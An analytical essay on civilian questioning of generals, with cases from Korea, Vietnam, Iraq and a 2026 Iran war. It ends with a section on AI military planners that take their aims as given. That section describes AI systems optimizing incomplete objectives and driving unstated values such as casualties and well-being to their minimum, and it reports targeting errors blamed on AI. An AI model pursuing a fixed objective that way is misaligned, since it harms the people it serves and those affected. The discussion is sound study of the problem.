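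According to Jaffe, Caine spoke more openly in the White House before the war. He raised the risk to munitions stocks and the danger that Iran would block the strait, but said his job was to offer options, not to push one. By August he seemed to want a way out. Citing unnamed sources, Zachary Cohen reported in CNN's *Trump's top general is 'looking for an off-ramp' from Iran war* that Caine had told other senior officials that escalation could backfire and that airpower alone was unlikely to achieve Trump's objectives. In late July, with Trump in the room, Caine described the drawbacks of a proposed operation and then added that "we could absolutely wreck them".

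Both statements can be true, since the United States could wreck much of Iran without getting what it wanted. But a president inclined to attack will remember the promise of destruction. Caine needed to say just as plainly that he doubted the destruction would make Iran accept Trump's terms. Huntington would have expected this of him too.

The account may be unfair to Caine. His spokesman dismissed the sources as "agenda-driven", and a White House official said that Caine gave the president unbiased information and many options. Trump also called off the July operation after Gulf allies told him they feared retaliation, though the munitions shortage Caine had raised was another factor.

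CNN's report supports the view that the war suffered from too little candid dialogue. In Yorktown Institute's *The President's Military Options Are Dangerously Limited*, Seth Cropsey blames a military culture that "increasingly intervenes in and seeks to set policy". He thinks relying on one official source of military advice is dangerous for the president, because a chairman who is the only source can pass off policy as professional opinion. The best evidence for his view is also in CNN's report, which says Caine met separately with the secretary of state, the director of the CIA and Vance so that they would agree before they saw the president. Whether to look for a way out of a war is a question of policy.

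Cropsey exaggerates Caine's isolation. American law makes the other service chiefs military advisers too and lets them submit dissenting views. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander in the Middle East, also briefed Trump on his options on 29 October, according to a *WSJ* report (2026). And Caine softened his objections in front of Trump, which a general determined to set policy would be unlikely to do. But Cropsey's remedy is to have more professionals advise the president, which Eliot Cohen could easily accept. In July parts of Cooper's command favoured the big operation while Caine was wary of it. On either reading, Trump needed to hear the two sides debate it.

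### Telling learning from drift

A government may change its war aim because it has learned something about what achieving it would require, how likely success is, or how much the aim is worth. If the aim changes without any such discovery, it has drifted, often towards whatever the armed forces have already done. Public statements look much the same in both cases, but a few signs help to distinguish learning from drift.

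Leaders who have learned something can usually say what it was. Truman's government could point to the Chinese army in Korea. Trump could have said that the Iranian regime had survived the loss of its leaders, so he would settle for less. Instead he claimed in late March that so many leaders had died that the regime had already changed. In November, according to Al Bayan's *ترامب نحو إبرام اتفاق دائم مع إيران*, he said he had never cared much about changing it.

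The American policy of 1951 acknowledged an earlier war aim by keeping Korean unification as a hope while no longer fighting for it. By contrast, the White House statement of 8 April 2026 claimed that its three aims had been the only ones "from day one".

It also matters whether anyone can tell if the new aim has been met. On 6 March Trump's press secretary explained that Iran would have surrendered unconditionally when the president decided it was no longer a threat. The next day Trump announced that Iran had surrendered, because its president had apologised to neighbouring countries for missile strikes. No general could plan for an aim like that, since nothing his forces did would show whether they had reached it. Reopening the strait is a much better aim in this respect, because people can see whether tankers get through safely.

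New orders are another sign of learning. Washington sent its commanders new directives after Inchon and again after the Chinese attack. The record on Iran is mixed. According to Grieco, the targets changed once the regime had survived. But CNN reported that by August, six months after the war had begun, a senior official at Central Command was emailing colleagues to ask for unconventional ways to put pressure on Iran.

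These signs can mislead anyone who sees only the public record. Jaffe suggests that Trump avoided binding aims so that he could negotiate freely, and a bargaining leader has good reason to hide the least he would accept. Historians can compare what Truman said with what he signed, but nobody outside the government can yet do that for Iran. Still, secrecy does not fully explain the signs, because a president does not need to call an apology a surrender to keep his aims hidden.

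Trump's decision in December to do without an agreement could be either. He said Iran had not done what it was supposed to do, which would be a fair lesson from the broken June agreement. But the truce had collapsed in July, and he was still asking for a "real deal" on 20 November. Max Boot, another member of the April panel, thought Trump was relying on the blockade to make Iran give in to his demands. Trump now presents the blockade as enough to keep the regime in check. Containing Iran would be a real war aim if he said how long the navy should maintain the blockade and what Iran could do to end it.

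## Whether civilian questioning leads to better wars

Cohen's weaker claim is that arguing over plans may help a government fight better even if its war aim stays the same. Most of his evidence for it comes from four leaders who questioned their commanders and won. A PBS NewsHour interviewer suggested to him that he could have hand-picked them. The political scientist Steve Saideman found Cohen's book persuasive but complained in Duck of Minerva's *Being Wrong* (2011) of "extreme selection bias". He wanted at least one case of a civilian who overrode good military advice and made a bad decision.

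If twenty wartime leaders question their generals closely, twenty others leave theirs alone, and ten in each group win, then questioning has made no difference. But a historian who studies four winners from the first group will find that successful leaders ask a lot of questions. If he adds a leader who left his generals alone and lost, the pattern will look even stronger. Cohen's book has roughly this design, with a chapter on failure that covers Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War, where he thinks civilians asked too little. To test whether questioning helps, he also needed to study leaders who questioned their generals and lost, and leaders who deferred to them and won.

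The Globalist's *The Pentagon's House Philosopher* (2002), a hostile essay on Cohen, argues that Woodrow Wilson and Franklin Roosevelt won the world wars by choosing good generals, John Pershing and George Marshall, and giving them a free hand. Wilson is a fair example, and a National Defense University reader also treats him as a possible exception among American presidents. Roosevelt is a poor example because in July 1942 he made Marshall prepare a landing in North Africa for that year, although Marshall wanted to save his forces for an invasion of France.

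### Leaders who intervened and lost

Adolf Hitler questioned his generals in great detail and memorised figures on guns and tanks. In December 1941 he took personal command of the German army. In July 1942 he divided his southern armies between Stalingrad and the oilfields of the Caucasus. In September he dismissed Franz Halder, the chief of the army's general staff, who had argued with him all summer. In November he refused to let the army surrounded at Stalingrad break out, and about 90,000 survivors surrendered early in 1943.

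Much of the case against Hitler as a commander comes from generals he had overruled. HistoryNet describes their memoirs as self-serving and the high command as hampered by internal feuds, poor intelligence and a lack of global vision. Halder wrote in his diary on 3 July 1941, less than two weeks into the invasion of the Soviet Union, that the campaign was practically won. Hitler had also intervened successfully. In February 1940 he took up General Erich von Manstein's idea of attacking through the Ardennes, which the heads of the army had rejected, and France fell that June.

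Churchill's failures are more awkward for Cohen because Churchill was one of Cohen's four model statesmen. In April 1940, when he was the minister in charge of the navy, the Admiralty, with his agreement, took British troops bound for Norway off their cruisers so that the ships could chase German warships. The Germans took the Norwegian ports the next day. Churchill then wavered between Trondheim and Narvik as the main target. He pressed General Pierse Mackesy to attack Narvik at once, but Mackesy refused because of the deep snow and his lack of landing craft. The Allies captured the town in late May and abandoned it less than two weeks later.

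In early 1941 Churchill sent troops from the North African desert to Greece, where the Germans soon defeated them. General Richard O'Connor, who had just destroyed an Italian army, wanted to press on to Tripoli instead. But his superior, General Archibald Wavell, and Dill, the head of the army, both recommended going to Greece. Churchill had even cabled his foreign secretary in February that nobody should feel obliged to go if it would be another "Norwegian fiasco". The Globalist nonetheless says that he ignored the pleas of his commanders on the spot and threw away the chance to take Tripoli. It also says he lost more than 50,000 men in Greece and Crete, but the usual figures are nearer 30,000, most of them prisoners.

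The Greek expedition is stronger evidence against Cohen's argument than The Globalist suggests, because Churchill invited his advisers to talk him out of it and they advised him to go ahead.

Churchill's decision to send two warships to deter Japan in the autumn of 1941 fits The Globalist's charge better. The Admiralty had wanted to assemble a larger, slower fleet in the Indian Ocean, but gave way to him. Japanese aircraft sank both ships on 10 December. According to The Globalist, Cohen thinks Churchill let his advisers talk him out of his operational mistakes, but they did not succeed in this case.

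### Whether dictation counts as dialogue

Cohen replies to such cases that a leader who dictates is not following his model. *Author Argues For Strong President During Wartime* (Martin, 2002) reports a speech at Harvard in which Cohen said the model was "not about bullying or intimidation". This rules out the Hitler of late 1942 as a counterexample. Officers who had seen Halder dismissed knew that an unwelcome estimate could damage their careers, so Hitler learned less and less about the war by questioning them.

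But the theory of unequal dialogue cannot be proved wrong if its defenders can dismiss any failure as not a real dialogue. Historians can avoid this problem by classifying the relationship between leader and officers before looking at the result. They could ask whether officers who contradicted the leader kept their jobs, whether the leader heard more than one plan, and whether he ever dropped his own. Churchill passes this test for most of the war, since he kept Brooke, who often contradicted him. Hitler does better in February 1940 than in 1942. Ben-Gurion fails over Latrun, where he overrode his chief of operations.

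Judged in this way, Cohen's theory is testable, and Greece is evidence against it. The theory also becomes more modest. Huntington, too, believed that leaders do better when they hear honest advice. Cohen adds that civilians should dig into military details and replace commanders who answer badly, but the four cases do not show how much that contributed to the victories.

In Duck of Minerva, Saideman proposes a middle position. He separates oversight, which tells civilians how the military is doing things, from discretion, the freedom to choose how to do them. He would have civilians watch closely but seldom give tactical orders, and control the war mainly by picking suitable commanders and rewarding success. His view draws on his research on Canadian forces in Afghanistan, where he found that a new generation of officers had adapted well in Kandahar once they had fewer restrictions. He gives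 the number of military police battalions to send to Baghdad as an example of a decision for soldiers, but in April 2003 this turned out to be one of the most political questions of the war.

### Vietnam

Many American officers blamed civilians for the defeat in Vietnam. President Johnson kept American ground troops out of the North, chose bombing targets at lunch in the White House, and increased the pressure in stages, hoping Hanoi would give in. In November 1965 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told him that massive measures against the North carried an acceptably low risk of Chinese or Soviet intervention if he acted soon. The critic in the Claremont Review of Books thinks the Chiefs were right, and that American forces could easily have taken Hanoi and destroyed its government.

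Cohen objects that the Chiefs had little evidence for their estimate. China sent about 320,000 troops to North Vietnam between 1965 and 1969, mostly to build and repair roads and railways and to man anti-aircraft guns. In 1950 it had attacked an American army that approached its border in Korea. Johnson may have controlled the bombing badly, but he had a good reason to limit the war.

H. R. McMaster, an army officer who later served as President Trump's national security adviser, gave a different account in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997). He used meeting records from 1963 to 1965 to argue that the president, the defence secretary and the Chiefs all failed. Johnson wanted to win the 1964 election and pass his domestic programme, so he preferred advice that would keep public attention off the war. McNamara kept the Chiefs at a distance. The Chiefs disliked gradual escalation, but each favoured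 his own service's solution, and they could not agree on a joint estimate of what winning would take. McMaster writes, in a sentence Cohen endorses, that this "left the initiative for planning with the proponents of graduated pressure".

The Joint Chiefs' staff did some of the necessary testing in 1964, when it ran two war games, code-named SIGMA, in which gradual bombing failed to break Hanoi's will and the United States was drawn into a bigger war. McMaster describes how little effect the games had on policy.

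Cohen's complaint that Johnson did not test his generals is a little unfair. In July 1965, before committing the army to a large ground war, Johnson asked them what would stop Ho Chi Minh from matching another 100,000 American troops with 100,000 of his own. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that this would only bring more of the enemy within reach of American forces. General Wallace Greene, the head of the Marine Corps, said the war would take five years and 500,000 troops. The American force peaked at a little over 540,000 in 1969.

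Johnson had therefore asked the right question and heard a good estimate of what the war would require, but he kept his aim of an independent, non-communist South Vietnam. Wheeler's answer assumed that North Vietnam would run out of men or patience first, and Johnson did not press him on it. The episode supports Cohen's view that one question is not enough, but not the idea that candid advice leads governments to choose more modest aims.

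The Claremont critic also objects that officials reviewed the war constantly, but their conclusions confirmed one another year after year. Cohen agrees that civilians had chosen the top officers for "political pliability". A president who appoints people because they agree with him will learn little by questioning them.

### Iraq in 2003

Rumsfeld asked many questions about the invasion of Iraq. Military planners first proposed something like the 1991 Gulf War, with a large build-up, a long air campaign and a deliberate advance that mostly avoided the cities. Cohen gives several sensible reasons for Rumsfeld's impatience with this plan. Turkey had refused to let the army use its territory, so the whole force had to gather in Kuwait, where it would be exposed to the chemical weapons Iraq was thought to have. A smaller, faster force might also capture the oilfields before Saddam Hussein could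 wreck them. American troops entered Baghdad in three weeks, so Rumsfeld was largely right about the invasion.

Civilian and military leaders disagreed in public about how many troops the occupation of Iraq would need. On 25 February 2003 a senator put the question to General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, who had commanded peacekeepers in Bosnia. Shinseki said something like several hundred thousand. Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, told another committee that this was "wildly off the mark". He said he found it hard to imagine that keeping order after Saddam would take more troops than defeating his army.

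Wolfowitz's argument was weak, since an invading army can drive round a town that an occupying army has to police. In April looters stripped government ministries while American soldiers looked on, with neither the numbers nor the orders to stop them. But nobody tried Shinseki's figure, so we don't know whether it would have been enough. Bremer also created some of the need for troops when he dissolved the Iraqi army in May.

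Saideman counts Iraq against Cohen because Rumsfeld was implicitly following Cohen's advice about civilian supremacy. In November 2002 The Globalist reported, citing Pentagon sources, that Rumsfeld, Wolfowitz and Douglas Feith were using arguments from Cohen's book against officers who opposed bold plans for Iraq. President Bush had put the book on his holiday reading list. It may well have given these men a respectable argument for what they already wanted to do, but there is no good evidence that it changed a decision.

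Soldiers have mostly blamed civilians for how the Iraq War went. Mara Karlin, a scholar and former Pentagon official, writes in a chapter reprinted by National Defense University that the army's study of the war harshly criticizes Rumsfeld and other civilians but makes military leaders look largely blameless. When she discussed the war with cadets at a service academy, they blamed Rumsfeld, Wolfowitz and Feith, and none named a general. She also cites a 2020 survey in which nearly 70 percent of veterans who had served since 2001 agreed that civilians who have not been to war should not question those who have.

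Karlin thinks civilians deserve much of this blame, but that the military has used it to avoid examining its own mistakes. One former senior officer told her that officers had failed to do their share in turning military results into political ones. An army that blames only civilians for losing a war will probably resent their questions when it fights again.

### The surge of 2007

In late 2006 the war in Iraq was going badly. General George Casey, the commander in Baghdad, and General John Abizaid, his superior, wanted to hand over responsibility to Iraqi forces, and the Joint Chiefs worried that sending more troops would exhaust the army. In January 2007 President George W. Bush announced that he would send more than 20,000 anyway. He replaced Casey with General David Petraeus, who told his troops to live among the population and protect it.

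In *The Right to Be Right*, Feaver (2011) uses the decision to judge two schools of thought. What he calls professional supremacists think the main challenge in wartime is giving the military an adequate voice and stopping civilians from micromanaging. Civilian supremacists, including Cohen, think the main challenge is ensuring that well-informed civilians direct the key decisions, even when the military disagrees.

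Feaver argues that neither school could have produced the surge. A president who deferred to his commanders would not have ordered it, because they advised against it. A president who simply overruled them might have provoked a "revolt of the generals" and lost the political support he needed at home. Bush took a middle course by going to the Pentagon in December to hear the Chiefs' objections and agreeing to enlarge the army and the Marine Corps to address their worry about exhaustion. Payne (2023) uses the surge and other Iraq war disputes to list the ways civilian leaders avoid political damage when they go against the military.

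The first half of Feaver's argument is strong, but the second half depends on a revolt that did not happen. Bush also may not have departed from Cohen's model, because he heard the generals out, met some of their objections and then decided against them, which is close to what Cohen recommends. Feaver had a stake in the question, since he worked on the National Security Council staff at the White House from June 2005 to July 2007, while it was developing the surge. This gave him unusual access, but he relies partly on interviews with unnamed people, which other scholars cannot easily check.

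Others think the military resisted more than Feaver's account suggests. In *Our Generals Almost Cost Us Iraq*, Owens relies on the journalist Bob Woodward to argue that senior officers first opposed the surge and then worked to undermine it. He compares Petraeus to Grant and writes that the new approach had brought the United States to the brink of victory. That judgment was premature, as the Islamic State captured much of northern Iraq in 2014.

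Violence fell sharply from the second half of 2007, but the extra troops were not the only possible reason. Sunni tribes in Anbar province had begun to turn against al-Qaeda in 2006, before Bush announced the surge. In *Testing the Surge* (2012), Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro tested the explanations using declassified local data on violence and 70 interviews with coalition officers. They concluded that the decline required both the troops and the tribal revolt. On their evidence, Bush's decision improved the course of the war, but it would have achieved much less a year earlier.

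The surge changed how American forces fought, but Bush still wanted an Iraq that could govern and defend itself. The surge is good evidence that a civilian who goes against his commanders' advice can improve how a war is fought.

The Iraq war is hard to grade as a whole because the same president presided over both the failure of 2003 and the improvement of 2007. Regan (2014) instead divides the war into decision points from 2001 to 2008 and judges the balance of power between civilians and soldiers at each one.

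### Working and shirking

Feaver's larger contribution is *Armed Servants* (2003), which applies principal-agent theory from economics to armies. Civilians decide how closely to monitor the military, and officers decide whether to work or shirk. Working means doing the job as civilians would want it done if they could see everything. Officers can shirk without being lazy, by leaking a plan they dislike, delaying it, or exaggerating the number of troops it would require.

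Whether the officer works or shirks depends on how far his preferences differ from the civilians', how likely they are to catch him, and whether he expects them to punish him. As a simplified example, suppose he values getting his own way at 10 and avoiding punishment at 40. With a 20 percent chance that civilians will catch and punish him, his expected loss is 8, so he shirks. If closer monitoring raises that chance to 40 percent, his expected loss rises to 16, so he works.

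Questioning is one form of monitoring, since a minister who asks where the fuel comes from is more likely to notice a padded estimate. Civilians can also use inspectors, rival services, journalists and outside experts. All of these take time or money, so sensible civilians monitor least where they and their officers already agree. Huntington's objective control is a special case in which civilians monitor little and officers work anyway. Feaver doubts that this describes the Cold War. He thinks civilians monitored closely then, and officers mostly worked because they expected punishment if they did not. He finds more shirking in the 1990s, when officers disagreed more with President Clinton and had less reason to fear him.

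The theory helps to explain why Shinseki got such a poor hearing. Civilians who believed the army had inflated its estimates in the 1990s to avoid missions it disliked had reason to discount a high number, but they couldn't tell from the number alone whether it was honest or padded. Asking Shinseki how he had reached his figure would have helped them tell, but Wolfowitz contradicted him in public instead.

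Feaver's theory is better at explaining whether an army obeys than whether its wars succeed. An army can carry out a bad plan exactly as ordered, and in 2003 Rumsfeld got roughly the invasion he had asked for. Like the simplest principal-agent models, the theory takes the civilians' preferences as given.

### The right to be wrong

Feaver argues that civilians have a right to be wrong, even when their generals would decide better, because voters choose and dismiss them. As he and Kohn put it in the National Defense University reader, soldiers are "the agents, not the principals". A general who disobeys a foolish but lawful order may save lives, but he also takes the decision away from the people entitled to make it.

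This right does not depend on results, so neither Iraq in 2003 nor the surge counts for or against it. For the same reason, it is not evidence that civilian questioning leads to better wars. The Claremont critic would rather ask who was right, but overlooks that a democracy needs a rule about who decides that holds even when the decision is bad.

Feaver and Kohn think the president has a right to hear workable options that fit his preferences, if only so that he can see how difficult they are. Officers who hide such options to steer him towards a better decision are shirking. The president's duty to listen is weaker, because nobody can enforce it, but a leader who refuses advice gives up his best chance of being right. A Hoover Institution essay, written with the occupation of Iraq in mind, adds that the Constitution requires officers to follow the president's orders but does not require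 them to stay silent while he makes poor plans.

Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, calls civilians' right to be wrong the principal norm for democracies and admits that it strains military professionalism, because it requires officers to carry out, with full effort, orders they expect to waste lives. Politicians also weaken this right, which does little if a president dares to use it only when a general agrees with him. A post published by Tufts University criticises policymakers and journalists who treat a military opinion as correct because it comes from someone in uniform, which makes it harder for an elected official to disagree.

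### Comparing governments

Two political scientists have looked for evidence beyond the records of a few famous leaders. In *Shaping Strategy* (2008), Risa Brooks, whose criticism of Huntington came up earlier, compared cases from Egypt, Britain, Germany, Pakistan, Turkey and the United States. She examined how well each state assessed its strategy rather than whether it won. Her criteria were whether leaders and officers shared information, whether the state had good institutions for analysing it, whether military plans fitted political and diplomatic ones, and whether everyone knew who had the authority to decide.

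Brooks explains the differences by how much political and military leaders disagree and which side has more power. Assessment is best when political leaders are clearly in charge and the two sides broadly agree. It is worst when they share power and disagree sharply, because each side hides information from the other.

Egypt before the 1967 war with Israel is her clearest example of the worst combination. President Gamal Abdel Nasser had lost much of his control over the army to Field Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer, who ran it through officers loyal to himself. Nasser escalated the crisis that May with a poor understanding of his army's condition, while many of his troops were still fighting in Yemen. On 5 June Israel destroyed most of his air force in a few hours. Anwar Sadat, who succeeded Nasser in 1970, established firmer control over the army and got much better assessments before he attacked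 Israel in 1973.

Despite better assessment, Sadat made a serious mistake. On 14 October 1973, a week into the war, he ordered his tanks forward to relieve pressure on Syria, although his chief of staff, Saad el-Shazly, warned that they would leave the cover of their anti-aircraft missiles. Egypt lost about 250 tanks that day.

Brooks places American planning for post-war Iraq between these extremes. Rumsfeld was clearly in charge but disagreed with many officers, and his methods of controlling the military kept dissenting views out of the analysis. This is a problem for Cohen, who distrusts harmony between statesmen and generals. If Brooks is right, a civilian who closely supervises officers with very different views can learn less as a result. Cohen could answer that he wants officers to voice disagreement, which requires them to trust that they can speak, and that Rumsfeld gave them little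 reason for that trust.

Her cases are better chosen than Cohen's because they include failures and vary the conditions she thinks matter. But there are only a handful, and she had to judge both the relationship and the quality of the assessment in each, so another scholar might classify some differently.

Tyler Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) covers many more governments and asks why states start conflicts that they go on to lose. It combines a cross-national data set on how leaders organise national security advice with detailed studies of China, India, Pakistan and the United States. Jost distinguishes three arrangements. In an integrated system, the military, diplomats and intelligence services all advise the leader, and they see and criticise one another's information. In a siloed system, they advise the leader separately. In a fragmented system, the leader largely shuts them out.

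Jost finds that miscalculation is least common in integrated systems. Officials who know that a rival agency will check their claims have a reason to be careful, and the leader does not have to spot every error himself. Churchill had to find the flaws in the invasion exercise through his own questions, but in an integrated system another department might have found them first. Many leaders nonetheless reject this arrangement because officials who can share information can also join forces against them, and some leaders accept worse advice to feel safer.

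This is the best evidence that the way information reaches a leader affects how well he chooses his conflicts. It is weaker evidence of cause, because a leader who feels secure may both trust his officials with information and have less need for a risky war. It also concerns decisions to start conflicts, while Cohen is mainly interested in questioning that continues after the fighting begins. The advisers Jost studies include diplomats and spies, so his finding supports competition among all of a leader's advisers more than it supports favouring civilians over soldiers.

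Brooks measures the quality of assessment, and Jost asks whether leaders correctly judged what they could achieve, but neither study tests whether discussion changes war aims.

The preparations for the 1973 war come closest to a test. In 1971 Shazly concluded that the Egyptian army could cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip about six to eight miles deep under the cover of its missiles, but could not retake all of Sinai. The war minister, General Muhammad Sadiq, wanted to wait until it could. Sadat dismissed Sadiq in October 1972 and prepared to fight for the strip, hoping that a limited success would force Israel and the United States to negotiate. Shazly's estimate suited this smaller war. But Sadat had publicly offered a partial settlement in February 1971, before Shazly became chief of staff, so he had probably already decided to seek the return of Sinai by negotiation, and then learned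 from Shazly how to fight for it.

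## An AI planner that takes its aims as given

In 1973 Shazly worked out how the Egyptian army could cross the Suez Canal, and Sadat decided what the crossing was for. A fixed-aim planner would do Shazly's share. Leaders give it an aim, such as recovering an island, and some limits, such as a deadline or a ban on striking the enemy's mainland. The system generates courses of action, estimates how likely each one is to achieve the aim, discards those that break a limit and ranks the rest. It treats the aim as complete, so it does not check whether the leaders would prefer a different one.

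### What planning tools did in 2025 and 2026

The tools that American commands bought or tested in these years did parts of a staff's work, and people supplied the aims. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for a system called Thunderforge. The commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to receive it first, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*. The military wanted software that could summarise large amounts of information, draft plans and orders, wargame courses of action automatically, and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks. None of these tasks involves deciding what a war is for, although the first uses were to include "strategic assessment".

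Thunderforge relies on AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps without a person prompting each one. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, has published a case for using them in joint planning. It describes them as working towards "an assigned, complex objective", so a fixed aim is part of the definition.

The Army's COA-GPT (COA stands for "course of action") is still experimental. Soldiers tried it at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, during the Army's largest exercise of this kind. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) says it could cut planning time from days or hours to seconds.

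Transportation Command, which moves American forces and supplies around the world, used AI during the war with Iran. Its commander, General Randall Reed, said in April that information technology and "some 'smart' systems" had helped it follow events and speed up "the development of options and decisions" (DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026)). These included rerouting aircraft and storing fuel in more places. Closer to the fighting, Palantir's Maven Smart System generated courses of action for American strike units, including the direction of attack and the munitions to use, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths.

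According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans 'faster and sooner' with AI*, the defence secretary instructs commanders to bring about certain outcomes, and Reed's staff then uses AI to produce options. Oxford (2026), in *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning*, reports that Space Command likewise gave its teams five campaign objectives before they tried AI tools in November 2025.

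*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) reports that in a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, an AI system produced courses of action in less than a minute, and 97 percent of them were viable and tactically valid. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard. But the vendor had cleaned up the data before the software received the problem, the experiment lasted only two weeks, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution". An Air Force colonel quoted in Breaking Defense (2026) attributed the 97 percent to the best of the machine solutions, so the figures may compare the best software with all the human planners. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in an earlier test in the same series, some of the AI's plans contained subtle errors, which take more expertise to correct than obvious ones.

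"Viable" in the Nellis test meant that a plan could work with the fuel and forces available, so a viable plan may still not be worth carrying out.

Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page, also advertises that the company's agents can cut "strategic and operational planning time" by 36 percent. Scale AI's *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense*, on the company's own website, applies the number to mission analysis, the early step in which a staff works out what its orders require. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news item that relays a Breaking Defense piece about Scale's e-book, credits the figure to independent testing by "a leading defense research organization" and adds that the teams' work was at least as good as that of control groups. None of the three names the organisation or gives the number of teams, so the figure remains a vendor's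 claim. The advertisement also overstates the saving by applying it to all planning time. If mission analysis takes a quarter of that time, a 36 percent saving there shortens the whole process by 9 percent.

### The case for the design

An AI planner that takes its aims as given has no military branch to protect, no career to advance and, if it works as designed, no opinion on whether the war is wise. It therefore lacks the usual motives for inflating an estimate, though the people who built it or supplied its data may have motives of their own.

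A planner that takes its aims as given appeals to a democracy mainly because it gains no say over policy. A planner that asked ministers whether they really wanted the whole island could nudge them towards an answer, and voters cannot dismiss the planner or the company that trained it. Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026) warns of "wrong influence" as well as wrong answers, because a system's recommendations can cut deliberation short or redirect attention. A planner that leaves the aim alone has fewer opportunities to do this, but it still influences leaders through the options it presents.

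Investigators can also audit its orders. They can read the aim, the limits and the data, then rerun the same version of the system with one thing changed, which they can't do with a human general. After a failed assault on the island, they could find out whether the planner would have recommended the blockade if the deadline had been sixty days. This works only if the government keeps the exact software and inputs, and Scale AI accordingly wants machine processes to be "traceable, bounded, and contestable".

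Responsibility stays with people, because the minister answers for the aim and the commander for approving the plan. Admiral Cooper promised something similar during the Iran war, writing that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's (2026) study of military decision software, opens by quoting him. Richards and Arrington would design the headquarters around the same principle, using AI to shrink the part of a staff that produces information while leaving largely intact the part that coordinates and answers for it. All this assumes that commanders do not simply accept whatever the software recommends.

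Leaders can still learn about their aims from a planner that takes those aims as given. Huntington's officer told ministers which of three policies their forces could carry out. Similarly, a minister can give a fixed-aim planner three aims in turn and have three sets of plans by the afternoon, along with a warning if no plan fits the limits. He can then choose among the aims knowing roughly what each would require, without the planner questioning any of them. A fixed-aim planner can therefore inform the choice of aims, as a dialogue planner can, but only for the aims that the minister thinks of trying.

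The practical difficulty is getting the government's aim to the planner intact. A president tells the defence secretary what he wants, the secretary instructs a commander, the commander's staff write objectives, and somebody types them in. "Soon" may become "30 days" along the way, and the planner will treat a staff officer's guess as government policy. The Army Research Laboratory calls communicating intent clearly to machines a major scientific hurdle. COA-GPT lets leaders direct its agents by drawing on a shared map, which can show where to land but not how many deaths the government would accept for the island.

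### An order to retake the island

Suppose the government that lost its island orders the planner to "retake the island within 30 days". The planner has three plans to compare.

| Plan | Chance of retaking the island within 30 days | Casualties |
|---|---|---|
| A. Assault | 0.9 | 4,000 |
| B. Blockade | 0.4 | 300 |
| C. Pressure for mutual withdrawal | 0 | 50 |

The planner recommends A because A has the best chance of success and casualties were not part of the aim. If a bloodier assault had a 0.91 chance of success and 8,000 casualties, the planner would rank it above A.

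A real planning tool would probably show the casualties, as this table does, and any minister who saw them could reject the ranking. Thunderforge's buyers asked for a comparison of risks for this purpose. But C scores zero, so nothing would lead a search guided only by the order to produce it, and the minister could not choose it.

The government now adds a limit of 1,000 casualties. This rules out Plan A, so the planner recommends B, which is probably closer to what the ministers want. But the planner still gives no weight to casualties within the limit. If it finds a riskier blockade with a 0.41 chance of success and 990 casualties, it will prefer that to B, accepting 690 more casualties to raise the chance of success by one percentage point.

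To rank the plans sensibly, the planner needs to know how many casualties the government would accept for the island. Choosing A over B raises the chance of success by 0.5 and adds 3,700 casualties, so A is better only if the government would accept more than 7,400 casualties to be certain of having the island back in 30 days. If it would accept 5,000, multiplying that number by each plan's chance of success and subtracting the plan's casualties gives scores of 500 for A and 1,700 for B.

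Plan C still earns no credit, because a mutual withdrawal does not retake the island. But if the ministers valued a mutual withdrawal at 3,000 on the same scale, and C had a 70 percent chance of achieving it, C would score 2,050 and beat the other two plans. The order would then have excluded the best plan, even though no minister had decided against it.

The deadline causes similar trouble. The blockade may well succeed in its eighth month, but the planner ignores anything it achieves after day 30. If the minister chose 30 days because winter storms will close the strait, the deadline belongs in the order. If he just picked a round number, thousands of people may die because of it. The order also omits the islanders' safety, how many missiles will be left for the next war, and whether the neighbour will come back in five years. The government can add each of these once somebody thinks of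 it.

### What happens to whatever the aim leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies when an incomplete objective does serious harm. It models this as a principal-agent problem in which conflict can arise even without a selfish agent, because the principal cannot write down everything she wants.

In the model, a human principal cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. She can name only some of them in the objective she gives an AI agent. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can raise one feature only by lowering another. Each feature has a minimum value. The agent keeps raising the named features for as long as it can.

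The first result is that if this process settles, every unnamed feature ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the agent could improve its score by lowering that feature slightly and using the freed resources to raise a named one, so the process would not have settled. The agent lowers the features its principal forgot to mention because doing so frees resources without reducing its score, and it needs no hostility towards them to do this.

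Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the site's value to them is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. If revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, the total is 16. The designers tell the system to raise only revenue and engagement. The total rises at first and reaches its maximum of 20 when all four features are at 5. But the system keeps raising revenue and engagement, because the total is not in its objective. If no feature can fall below zero, it finishes with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being at zero, a total of about 14, which leaves the designers worse off than at the start.

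The paper's main theorem shows that the losses can be much larger. It applies when pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as tends to happen when each further gain is worth less or uses more resources than the one before. If a feature the objective leaves out can also fall far enough, then pursuing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes the principal's welfare below any given level. This holds for every method of optimising, so using a cleverer agent does not prevent it.

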